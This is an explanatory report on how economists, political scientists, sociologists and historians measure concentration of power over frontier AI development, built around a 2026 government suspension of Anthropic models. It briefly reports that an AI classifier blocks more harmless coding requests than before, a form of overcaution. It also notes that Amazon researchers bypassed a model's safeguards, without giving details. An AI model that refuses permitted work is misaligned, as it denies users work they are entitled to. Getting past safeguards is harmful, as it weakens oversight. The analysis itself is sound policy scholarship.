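# Measuring concentration of power over frontier AI development: methods from economics, political science, sociology and history

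## What power over frontier AI development means

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and deciding how to train them, who may use them and how they behave. Only a few companies do this work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They rely on a few others for chips and data centres, and governments can help or stop them. Measuring the concentration of power over this work means finding out how few actors hold most of it. Economists measure shares of markets and assets, political scientists study voting rules and the outcomes of decisions, sociologists examine the ties between organisations, and historians make comparisons with earlier concentrations of power.

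An observer might count revenue, chips, board seats or the legal authority to ban a product, and can reach different conclusions about who is powerful depending on that choice. Measuring concentration therefore starts with a list of the decisions at stake and a definition of power.

### The chain of decisions

A series of decisions determines whether a frontier model reaches the public. A developer must first obtain compute, meaning advanced chips and the data centres that run them. It then trains the model, sets its behaviour, including what it refuses and whose instructions it follows, tests it for dangerous abilities, and releases or withholds it. The developer may also sell the model to a military. At any point, someone may stop the work or withdraw a finished product.

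| Decision | Who ordinarily makes it | Who else could make it or block it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy compute | The developer's executives and board | Chip designers and manufacturers, cloud companies, investors, governments that control chip exports |
| Train | Executives and research leads | Cloud companies that host the training, governments |
| Set behaviour | The developer's policy and training staff | Government agencies, large customers |
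| Test | The developer's own testers | Government institutes and private evaluators, if they have access |
| Release or withhold | Executives and board | Governments, cloud companies that resell the model |
| Sell to a military | Executives, with the defence ministry as buyer | Legislatures, courts |
| Stop | Executives and board | Governments, suppliers, staff who refuse to go on |

A simple count of AI companies misses the right-hand column, which mattered a good deal in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards for weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Statement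 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, eased the block by allowing a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5. This put a cabinet member in the position of approving a company's customers. Anthropic also changed how Fable behaves by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company worked closely with the government while training the classifier, which blocks more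 harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June.

Developers make some of these decisions alone. In April 2026 Anthropic judged a Mythos model too dangerous for the public and let only a few dozen vetted organisations test it, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Developers have less control over military sales, where Anthropic could refuse some uses but the government could make refusal expensive. Anthropic sought to rule out fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The US government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk and proposing contract terms that would let it freely use any AI it buys. The two sides were still in court over the designation in July.

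### Getting someone to do otherwise

Two definitions underlie much of the research on power. The German sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", in the translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the American political scientist Robert Dahl, offers a version that is easier to apply, in which an actor A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". By this definition, a policeman who turns traffic off its usual course has some power over it, while someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right, when they already do, has none.

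Power over a company means being able to get it to do something it would not otherwise do. A minister who asks a company to delay a model has not exercised power over it if the company agrees but could not have finished the model in time anyway.

Dahl thought the statement "A has power over B" was not very informative unless it also specified the base of the power (the resource A can draw on), the means by which A uses it, the scope (which of B's actions it affects) and the amount, which Dahl expressed as a change in probability. In the June case, the base was shaky legal authority over exports. Reddie points out that the models never left the United States, since foreigners reached them through the cloud, and that nobody has settled whether such access counts as an export. The means was a letter that, by Mondaq's account, set a 90-minute deadline. The scope was access to two models, while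 Anthropic's others stayed available. The amount can be judged by comparing the order, which ended the release, with officials' earlier attempt to persuade the company to pause it, which failed, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

The Commerce Department already had its authority on 11 June. Dahl called a base of power "inert, passive" until someone exploits it, and most of the figures in public debate about AI, such as chips owned or money raised, describe bases. These figures are useful because a developer without chips cannot train anything. But comparing bases amounts to comparing power only if we also assume that the larger base would change what other people do.

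The opposite error is to count only power that someone has visibly used. The political theorist Steven Lukes came to see power as a capacity that its holder may never exercise. OpenAI's conduct later that June fits this view. At the government's request, and without any reported order, the company limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not quite optimal (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then, the government had issued an order after a request was refused. That example seems likely to have influenced OpenAI, although only the company knows what it would have done without it.

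Weber and Dahl treat intent differently, and the difference can change who counts as powerful. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Hendrix (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that alarmed officials, and concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised with the White House triggered the order. Dahl's measure does not depend on what the actor wanted, so Amazon had influence over the release of another company's model if the order would not have come without the warning. Weber's definition includes the actor's will, so if Jassy meant only to report a flaw, the shutdown was not an exercise of Amazon's power.

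Both definitions concern power over other people. A second tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt, treats power as the ability to act, or "power to". In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff similarly separates collective power, a group's capacity to reach its common goals, from distributive power, which concerns who has power over whom. A model that finds flaws in software adds to the power to defend or attack a network. If every bank and hospital can use it on the same terms, none of them gains power over the rest, but the company that sets the terms may. The concentration that matters for frontier AI is concentration of power over others, but uneven access to new abilities is one of the main ways to get that power.

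The political philosopher Iris Marion Young held that power is a relation and cannot be divided up like a stock of goods, and that in modern industrial societies it is widely dispersed even where domination is severe. This is a serious objection to measuring how power is distributed. The first claim seems right, since a company with 30% of the chips does not have 30% of the power. The second applies less here, because identifiable people, often very few of them, make the decisions in the table. Because of the first claim, anyone measuring power should say what each share is a share of and then show how it changes somebody's conduct.

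### Three faces and four sources

Some power never shows up as a quarrel with a winner. Political theorists therefore speak of three faces of power.

The first is winning a decision on which the parties publicly disagree, as the Commerce Department did despite Anthropic's stated objections.

The second form of power is agenda control, added by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in which an actor keeps an issue from coming up for decision at all. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. In October the administration had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Even if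 this secrecy is not a deliberate attempt to avoid argument, it has some of the same effect, because people find it hard to contest a rule they cannot read.

Lukes added the third face of power, which is shaping people's preferences so that they want what suits the powerful and no conflict arises. A developer could exercise it through the answers its models give to hundreds of millions of users, or by persuading the public that one path for AI is inevitable. This face is the hardest to establish because engineered consent looks much like consent people would have given anyway. A researcher who assumes that consent was engineered, without independent evidence, can find domination wherever people are content.

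The faces describe how power works. To say where it comes from, many researchers use a scheme by the historical sociologist Michael Mann. Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, distinguishes four sources, which Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, summarises:

- **Ideological** power belongs to organisations concerned with meaning, norms and ritual. Churches are the classic case. A company that decides how a widely used model talks about right and wrong has a modest claim to some.
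- **Economic** power comes from control over producing and distributing what people need. Chips, data centres and revenue belong here.
- **Military** power is organised physical violence. AI developers have none of their own, but they can supply those who do, or decline to.
- **Political** power is the regulation of a territory by a state. The June order was an instance.

Mann separates military from political power because many states have not controlled all the armed forces on their own soil, and generals have overthrown the governments they served. Each kind of power can also turn into another, which Domhoff compares to the conversion of energy in physics. Mann saw the four sources of power as overlapping networks of people and organisations, and rejected the idea that they are separate dimensions of one whole. For example, Amazon's position as a cloud company is economic, but its chief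 executive could also take a concern to the White House. An assessor who scores the four sources separately and adds up the scores may therefore count one advantage twice.

### High concentration and extreme concentration

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) gives the most demanding definition in current use. It reserves the term for a scenario in which AI gives one actor, or a small group, enough power to severely disempower most people, and in which the resulting order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over facts and knowledge).

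A case must meet all three parts of the definition. First, AI must enable the actor to gain the power (acquisition), whether through better models than anyone else has, control of hardware, or a combination of AI with something the actor already held, such as a security service. Second, the actor must use the power in a way that strips a majority of people of political voice, economic standing, physical security or the means to find out what is true (disempowerment). Third, the usual ways of undoing this arrangement must stop working (entrenchment), for instance because a ruler with loyal AI systems no longer needs the officials and officers who could once have refused to obey.

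Figures from Stead and Hobbs show that control of hardware can be highly concentrated and still fall well short of this. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two thirds of the world's AI compute. These shares bear on acquisition, but by themselves they don't show whether most people have lost the ability to resist or whether the position would survive a rival, a court or an election. The June order also falls far short. It put one official in charge of who could use two leading models, and he lifted it after 18 days.

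The definition leaves much to judgement. It sets no thresholds for "severely" or "meaningfully", and entrenchment is easiest to recognise when it is too late to act. An assessor who waits for proof of all three parts will never raise an early alarm. It makes more sense to gather evidence on each part separately and reserve "extreme" for cases that satisfy all three.

### What prices and market shares leave out

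Analysts usually measure concentration first by market shares, and infer a seller's power over its buyers from prices. Both measures cover only the relation between a seller and its customers. Several of the decisions in the table, such as setting the rule on what a model will refuse or ordering a training run to stop, have no market or price, so neither measure can show who could make them.

Power over frontier AI development can be concentrated even when market shares are equal. If five developers had equal sales and competed hard on price, an economist would find little to worry about in their shares. Yet one of the five might be controlled by a single founder whom no board can remove, and another might have so much influence over its regulator that it gets the rules it wants. If one government can shut down any of the five by sending a letter, that government alone holds power over the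 decision to release.

The June 2026 shutdown came close to the last case. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among other models, could identify the same software flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. Customers therefore had close substitutes for that task, which limited what the government's order could achieve but did not protect Anthropic from it. The substitutes may have contributed to the order's later reversal. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal as a sign of how hard it was to keep up the restriction while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. That is plausible but not the only reading, because the government also gained concessions. Sobhan reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious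 activity, and that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

### What an assessor has to fix first

Whether power looks concentrated can depend on whether it is measured across companies, their controlling shareholders, suppliers or states. In June 2026, there were several rival developers, but only one government could withdraw Anthropic's newest models worldwide.

Power over a developer, over its customers and over the public are different relations, and they are hard to add together. Dahl compared a professor who can make ten students turn up for a Friday exam with a police department that can stop about half the drivers on nearby streets from overstaying the parking limit. He concluded that there was no way to say which had more power without an arbitrary rule for weighing the number of people against the degree of control.

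An actor's power may vary widely across the decisions in the table. Nvidia, for example, has enormous influence over the purchase of compute but no obvious say in what a model refuses to do.

How long power appears to last depends on what an assessor counts. The order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, but the threat to repeat it had no stated end. On 1 July, an assessor would have found that the Commerce Department had no power over Fable if counting only restrictions in force, but nearly as much as on 12 June if counting standing authority.

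## Measuring shares: laboratories, suppliers, owners and states

Most measures of concentration start with a list of actors and each one's share of something. Economists usually list companies and their sales. Political scientists list parties and their seats in parliament, or states and their armies and industries. Both fields turn the shares into a single number with nearly the same arithmetic, and differ mainly in what they count.

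### One formula in three disciplines

Suppose that four laboratories, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the compute suitable for frontier training. The economists' standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

Squaring gives large holders more weight, so Laboratory A, which has four times as much compute as D, adds sixteen times as much to the index. The index would be 10,000 if one holder had all the compute and 100 if a hundred holders had equal shares. American competition authorities, who use the index to judge mergers, treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

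Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of holders, which is 3.3 here. These four laboratories are therefore as concentrated as 3.3 equal ones would be. Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera's *"Effective" Number of Parties* (1979) applies the same calculation to political parties. A parliament whose four parties hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the seats has 3.3 effective parties. The calculation does not measure voting power, so two parties with 51% and 49% of the seats count as 2.0 effective parties, even though the larger can win every vote under simple majority rule.

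James Lee Ray and J. David Singer adapted the sum of squares to states in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* (1973). With N holders, the sum cannot fall below 1/N (taking shares as fractions), so four holders can never score less than 2,500 on the HHI and two can never score less than 5,000. Ray and Singer subtracted this minimum and rescaled the result, so that 0 means equal shares and 1 means a single holder:

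√[(sum of squared shares − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

For the four laboratories, the Ray-Singer index is √[(0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75], or 0.26. This seems to show much less concentration than an HHI of 3,000 because the Ray-Singer index mostly reflects how unequal the listed holders are, whereas the HHI also rises when there are fewer of them. Two equally matched superpowers score 0 on the Ray-Singer index and 5,000 on the HHI, and the HHI better describes how concentrated power is for anyone outside the two.

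The Ray-Singer index also depends heavily on how many actors are listed. If the list holds only the two superpowers, the score is 0. If it also holds the other 191 members of the United Nations, each with a share of zero, the score is 0.71. The HHI is 5,000 in both cases. Since concentration here means how few actors hold most of something, the HHI and the effective number are safer measures. An assessor who reports the Ray-Singer index should give N beside it.

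### The same compute, grouped four ways

The four laboratories may not be independent. Suppose A and B rent their compute from the same cloud company, one founder controls both B and C (perhaps through special voting shares), and A, B and C all have their headquarters in one state. Each laboratory still uses the same chips, but the shares now depend on whether we measure them by laboratory, supplier, owner or state.

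| Unit of analysis | Shares (%) | HHI | Effective number | Ray-Singer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.26 |
| Cloud supplier | 70, 20, 10 | 5,400 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| Controlling person | 50, 40, 10 | 4,200 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| State | 90, 10 | 8,200 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

Combining two holders with shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2*ab*, so putting A and B under one supplier adds 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400 points, and putting B and C under one founder adds 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200.

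The state row suits a decision like the withdrawal of June 2026, while the laboratory or the controlling person is usually the better unit for decisions about what a model refuses to do. Each regrouping also assumes that the larger unit can act as one and direct everything in its share. A cloud company whose contracts require it to keep serving A and B has less control over their 70% than the table implies.

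Averaging the four rows would be a mistake, since the same chips appear in all of them. One row can also easily improve while the others stay the same. Splitting A into two laboratories of 20% each would cut the first HHI to 2,200, but the state row would not change if both halves stayed in the same country.

The index also doesn't depend on who holds which share. If D had 40% of the compute and A had 10%, the HHI would still be 3,000. This matters in practice, as the figures below for the United States and China show.

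### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for many of the layers that frontier AI depends on, from refined minerals to the use of finished models. The usage data come from OpenRouter, a platform that developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Market-research firms (Synergy Research Group, Counterpoint Research and TrendForce) supplied the figures for cloud services, memory and packaging, and the research organisation Epoch AI the counts of model releases.

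Akimitsu sorts data into four tiers of confidence. "Measured" figures are official statistics or primary counts, "derived" figures are calculated from measured ones, "modeled" figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions, and "proxy" figures are substitutes for what an assessor wants to know.

| What Akimitsu counted | Largest share | HHI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models, by provider | 19% | about 1,150 | OpenRouter, July 2026; proxy |
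| Cloud services, by company | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | Synergy, 2025 revenue; proxy |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | Counterpoint estimate, 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | TrendForce estimate, 2025 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | One maker, so the maximum by construction |
| Frontier models released, by developer | – | about 490 | Epoch AI count, 2025 |
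| Frontier models released, by developer's country | – | about 5,500 | Epoch AI count, part of 2026 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Market shares of about 57, 22 and 21% would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,174. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the processor.

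Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises towards the physical inputs, while public debate and regulators focus on models and cloud services, the least concentrated layers. This seems right among companies, where the gap between scores of 1,150 and 8,100 is too large for data errors to explain. The pattern continues to minerals, where China's 99% share of primary gallium production gives a score of 9,804, but part of that rise comes from counting countries instead of companies. Even model releases score higher when counted by country than memory does when counted by company.

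The packaging figure has a narrower problem, because it measures TSMC's share of CoWoS, which is TSMC's own packaging process. Defining a market around one company's process makes that company look dominant, and TSMC's share would probably be lower if the count included rival processes such as Intel's. The bottleneck is still real, since a chip designed for one process cannot quickly move to another. An HHI does not measure how long a buyer would need to replace a lost supplier, so that has to be measured separately.

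For AI chips themselves, Akimitsu had only the leading supplier's share, 86%, and so gave no index. The index must still lie between 7,396 points (86²), which is the leader's contribution alone, and 7,592, which it would reach if a single rival held the other 14%. The definition of the market makes a much bigger difference than the missing shares. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chips at 83% by value, which gives a minimum of 6,889, while Wu, in *Computational Social Scientists Need to Care About the Competitiveness of the AI Market*, cites 95% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), which gives a minimum of 9,025. A count of GPUs leaves out the chips that Google designs for itself, although they do much the same work.

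### How far the proxies can be trusted

OpenRouter's data leaves out people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app and companies that buy directly from a developer. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66% of the platform's activity in July 2026, against 33% for American developers. Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Cheap models will always have a larger share of usage than of revenue, but a gap this wide suggests that the platform's customers are unlike the market as a whole. Akimitsu's figure of 1,150 is therefore a reasonable measure of how much choice OpenRouter's customers exercise, but weak evidence about how many companies matter at the frontier.

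Counting releases gives a minor model as much weight as the best one in the world. A developer that puts everything into one large model gets a smaller share than one that releases five modest ones. An index of 490 means an effective number of about 20 developers, but probably fewer than 20 companies could train a leading model at the end of 2025. The number is so high because the count covers 164 models for that year.

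The figures of 490 by developer and about 5,500 by country also aren't directly comparable, because they come from different years. The country figure is based on only 23 models released up to July 2026, and Akimitsu marks it as provisional. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of a little over 4,000. Model releases are still far more concentrated by country than by company, but by a factor of about eight rather than eleven.

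Cloud revenue is a poor guide to AI compute because it also covers ordinary storage and web hosting, and because it includes only what companies rent to others. Meta, for example, has a huge stock of AI chips but is missing from the cloud figures because it has no cloud business. Akimitsu puts the combined share of the three largest cloud companies at 63% in 2025, while the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts it at 74% in 2023. These figures come from different sources, which may define the share differently, so they don't show that it fell by eleven points.

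### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

Better data on compute appeared during 2026. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each large company has acquired, using sellers' accounts, analysts' reports and information about data centres. It converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

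As with the four laboratories, the measured concentration of real chips depends on how the shares are grouped. If Google has 25% and the other four American companies split their 46% evenly, the HHI by owner is about 1,150, and a less even split would raise it. When shares are grouped by the owner's home country, the five companies' combined 71% alone adds more than 5,000 to the HHI.

Most of the companies that own the chips do not train the leading models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so an index of owners gives two of the most important developers shares close to zero. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) fills this gap by estimating how much compute five frontier developers had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

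| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The medians give an HHI of about 2,220 and an effective number of 4.5. Uncertainty about one developer changes the index little. If the others stay at their medians, the HHI remains between about 2,200 and 2,450 wherever Google DeepMind's figure falls in its range. Within that range, Google DeepMind could be well ahead of OpenAI or behind Anthropic, so an assessor can be fairly confident about how concentrated this group is without knowing who leads it.

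The choice of denominator matters more, because these are shares of what five developers use. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15%. Measured against the world total, the five would contribute no more than about 555 points to the HHI. That smaller figure is appropriate for studying who uses AI chips in general, but the higher figure for the five developers alone is a better guide to who could train the next leading model, because chips that run advertising systems or thousands of small businesses' software are not used for frontier development.

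Google DeepMind was using about a third of the compute that Google owned. The rest ran Google's other products or was rented to outside customers, and Google could in principle move some of it to its own laboratory as contracts allowed. OpenAI would have to find somebody willing to rent it more. If power is a capacity that its holder may not yet have used, as Lukes argued, then Google's 26% share understates its position.

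Regrouping the five developers by supplier is messier than in the invented example, where each laboratory had one supplier. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The HHI would rise from 2,220 to about 3,220 if all of Anthropic's compute came from Google and all of OpenAI's from a single supplier. It would fall to about 1,990 if each of the two split its demand evenly among its main suppliers. These hypothetical cases show that counting by supplier does not always make power look more concentrated. The result depends on contracts whose details are mostly private. Supply arrangements also change quickly. By September 2026 SpaceX was renting compute to Anthropic and Google, two of its rivals.

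### Assigning shares to states

A chip can belong to a company from one country, sit in a second and serve customers from a third. National shares depend heavily on which of these countries the chip is assigned to. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one position in production or operations on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position by headquarters and four by territory. Liu and Turobov note that neither connection is enough to establish government control. A government can regulate a foreign-owned factory on its territory and put pressure on a domestic company's operations abroad, but its powers differ in the two cases.

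Counted by owner, Chinese companies have a little over 5% of compute. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to count chips by where they ended up, and put China's share of the compute added worldwide since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' at 72%. The count by owner leaves out smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. Including them would add about three percentage points to the Chinese share. Neither Chinese share includes the compute that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres outside China, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates at about a fifth of their compute.

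The US government has started to count by user as well. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of compute. According to ChinaTalk, the rule treats a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The rule therefore applies to a Chinese company renting machines in Malaysia, even though a count by territory would assign those machines to Malaysia.

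Comparing countries also shows that an HHI does not identify which one leads. OpenRouter's activity in July 2026 was 66% Chinese and 33% American, which gives an index of about 5,450. The world's compute by location is 72% American and 10% Chinese, which gives an index of at least 5,280. The two numbers are almost the same, but China leads in the first case and the United States in the second. An assessment that reported only the index would omit the leader's identity, which is the most important fact in both cases.

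Treating a state as a single holder can also mislead. Epoch AI's "China" category covers both private and state-owned companies, and does not mean that the Chinese government owns the chips. The American share belongs to companies that compete with one another and sometimes sue their own government. Counting by state is therefore more useful for analysing export controls than for analysing everyday decisions about training and release.

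### Concentration is not market power

Economists have long warned against inferring market power, the ability to keep prices above what competition would allow, from concentration alone. Akimitsu, whose study consists entirely of concentration figures, repeats a version of this warning from the economist Carl Shapiro. A company may have a large share because it is better than its rivals, and a seller with a large share cannot raise prices if newcomers can enter easily or its buyers are powerful. Judging market power therefore requires studying the particular market to learn why concentration rose.

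Anyone who looked only at OpenAI's share of the market for AI models in late 2024 would have overestimated its power over customers. When the first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024) circulated in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI still led comfortably in users and revenue, but according to many observers, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

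Korinek and Vipra nevertheless expect pressure towards concentration. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a developer with more customers can spread the cost further. One general model can also serve many trades, which gives its owner an advantage over specialists. They worry that the market could tip towards a single winner, and that companies which own several stages of production could disadvantage rivals that depend on them. Their own evidence includes the counterexample of xAI, which was founded in March 2023 and had a model among the top three within 17 months. This shows that a newcomer could reach the frontier, at least with an enormous budget.

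The OECD's figures from 2026 also give mixed evidence on concentration. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the price of a given quality of model fell by nearly 80%. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from 2 to 8, and they typically held that position for only a few months. But the supply of chips, cloud services and data remained concentrated, and the United States and China produced the overwhelming majority of leading models. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. The OECD says further analysis, including of how the companies behave, is needed to determine whether this concentration harms competition.

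Falling prices are good evidence that developers had little power over what ordinary customers paid, but weaker evidence about who gets access at all. The OECD notes that companies may offer their most capable models selectively, to the benefit of large incumbents. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI becomes able to do any intellectual work, a concentrated market would probably give the companies in control unprecedented power over social and political life as well as over prices. Today's market shares can't confirm or refute this conditional forecast.

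Counts of companies can also overstate how many independent competitors there are. Wu describes how Google licensed the models of a smaller developer, Character.ai, and hired its founders. Character.ai then stopped developing new language models, but a list of companies would still include it. Calculating a separate index for each layer of AI production can also understate concentration, because no single index reflects the advantage of operating in every layer at once. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), summarising work by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, reports that only a couple of companies operate in all five layers, from chips to consumer products. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out compute, trains models and sells products built on them, but each layer's index counts it as one competitor among several.

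## Measuring who controls a company or government from within

A count that gives Google a quarter of the world's AI chips treats the company as a single actor and doesn't show who inside it decides how the chips are used. That person need not own much of the company. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon and Google each had a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Yet both hold a class of share that carries almost no votes (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

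Other holders have more control than their stakes suggest. According to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), Elon Musk has a claim on about 42% of SpaceX's profits but holds more than 80% of its votes, because his shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business but can appoint and remove all of its directors.

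### Votes and voting power

Even a share of the votes can be a poor measure of power. Suppose three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, and a decision needs more than half. None can win alone but any two can win together, so the holder of 2% is as useful an ally as either of the others.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik turned this observation into a voting power index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Imagine that voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time. At some point a new voter turns a losing group into a winning one, and that voter is pivotal. The Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders of joining in which a given voter is pivotal:

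φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!

Here n is the number of voters, and the sum runs over every group S that loses without voter *i* and wins with it. |S| is the number of voters in the group, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1.

Three voters can join in six orders. With blocks of 49%, 49% and 2%, the second to join is always pivotal, and each voter comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third. A voter with 50.1% is pivotal in every order, so that voter's index is 1 and everyone else's is 0, however the others divide the remaining 49.9%.

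The HHI ranks these cases in the wrong order. It is 4,806 for blocks of 49, 49 and 2, which gives an effective number of 2.1 holders. It is only about 2,510 for one block of 50.1 and thousands of tiny ones, which gives an effective number of 4.0, even though a single holder decides everything.

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf used in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965), ignores the order in which voters join. For each voter, we count the winning combinations that would lose if that voter left, then divide by the sum of these counts for all voters. This gives the same answers as the Shapley-Shubik index for the two cases above, but different ones for blocks of 50, 25 and 25, where the largest holder has two thirds of the power by Shapley-Shubik and three fifths by Banzhaf. An assessor should name the index used.

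Banzhaf's best-known example was the governing board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A proposal needed 58 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it, so the other three had no power to change the result, even though one of them held 18% of the votes.

Shapley and Shubik applied their index to the US federal government, where a bill needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of both houses without it. They found that a representative, a senator and the president had power in the ratio 2:9:350.

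### Anthropic's two votes

Anthropic's October 2026 filing separates control of shareholder votes from control of the board. Seven of the company's co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single "Class F" share. Lichtenberg reports that this share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, while the public's Class A shares divide the other 49.9%, however many there are. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds another special share, which elects four of the seven directors.

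Adding the founders' 50.1% of the votes to the trust's 57% of the board seats makes no sense, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*; the total would be 107%. Founder LLC has an index of 1 in the shareholders' vote, and all the Class A holders together have 0. The trust has an index of 1 in the choice of most directors and the founders have 0, although the founders' share of the votes normally settles who fills the other three seats.

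Seven people own Founder LLC, so its power must in turn be divided among them. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, reports that each founder has one vote and that a majority directs the Class F share, with a higher threshold for some decisions. On ordinary matters, any four founders can therefore control 50.1% of the company's votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* also notes. Each founder, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has one seventh of that power.

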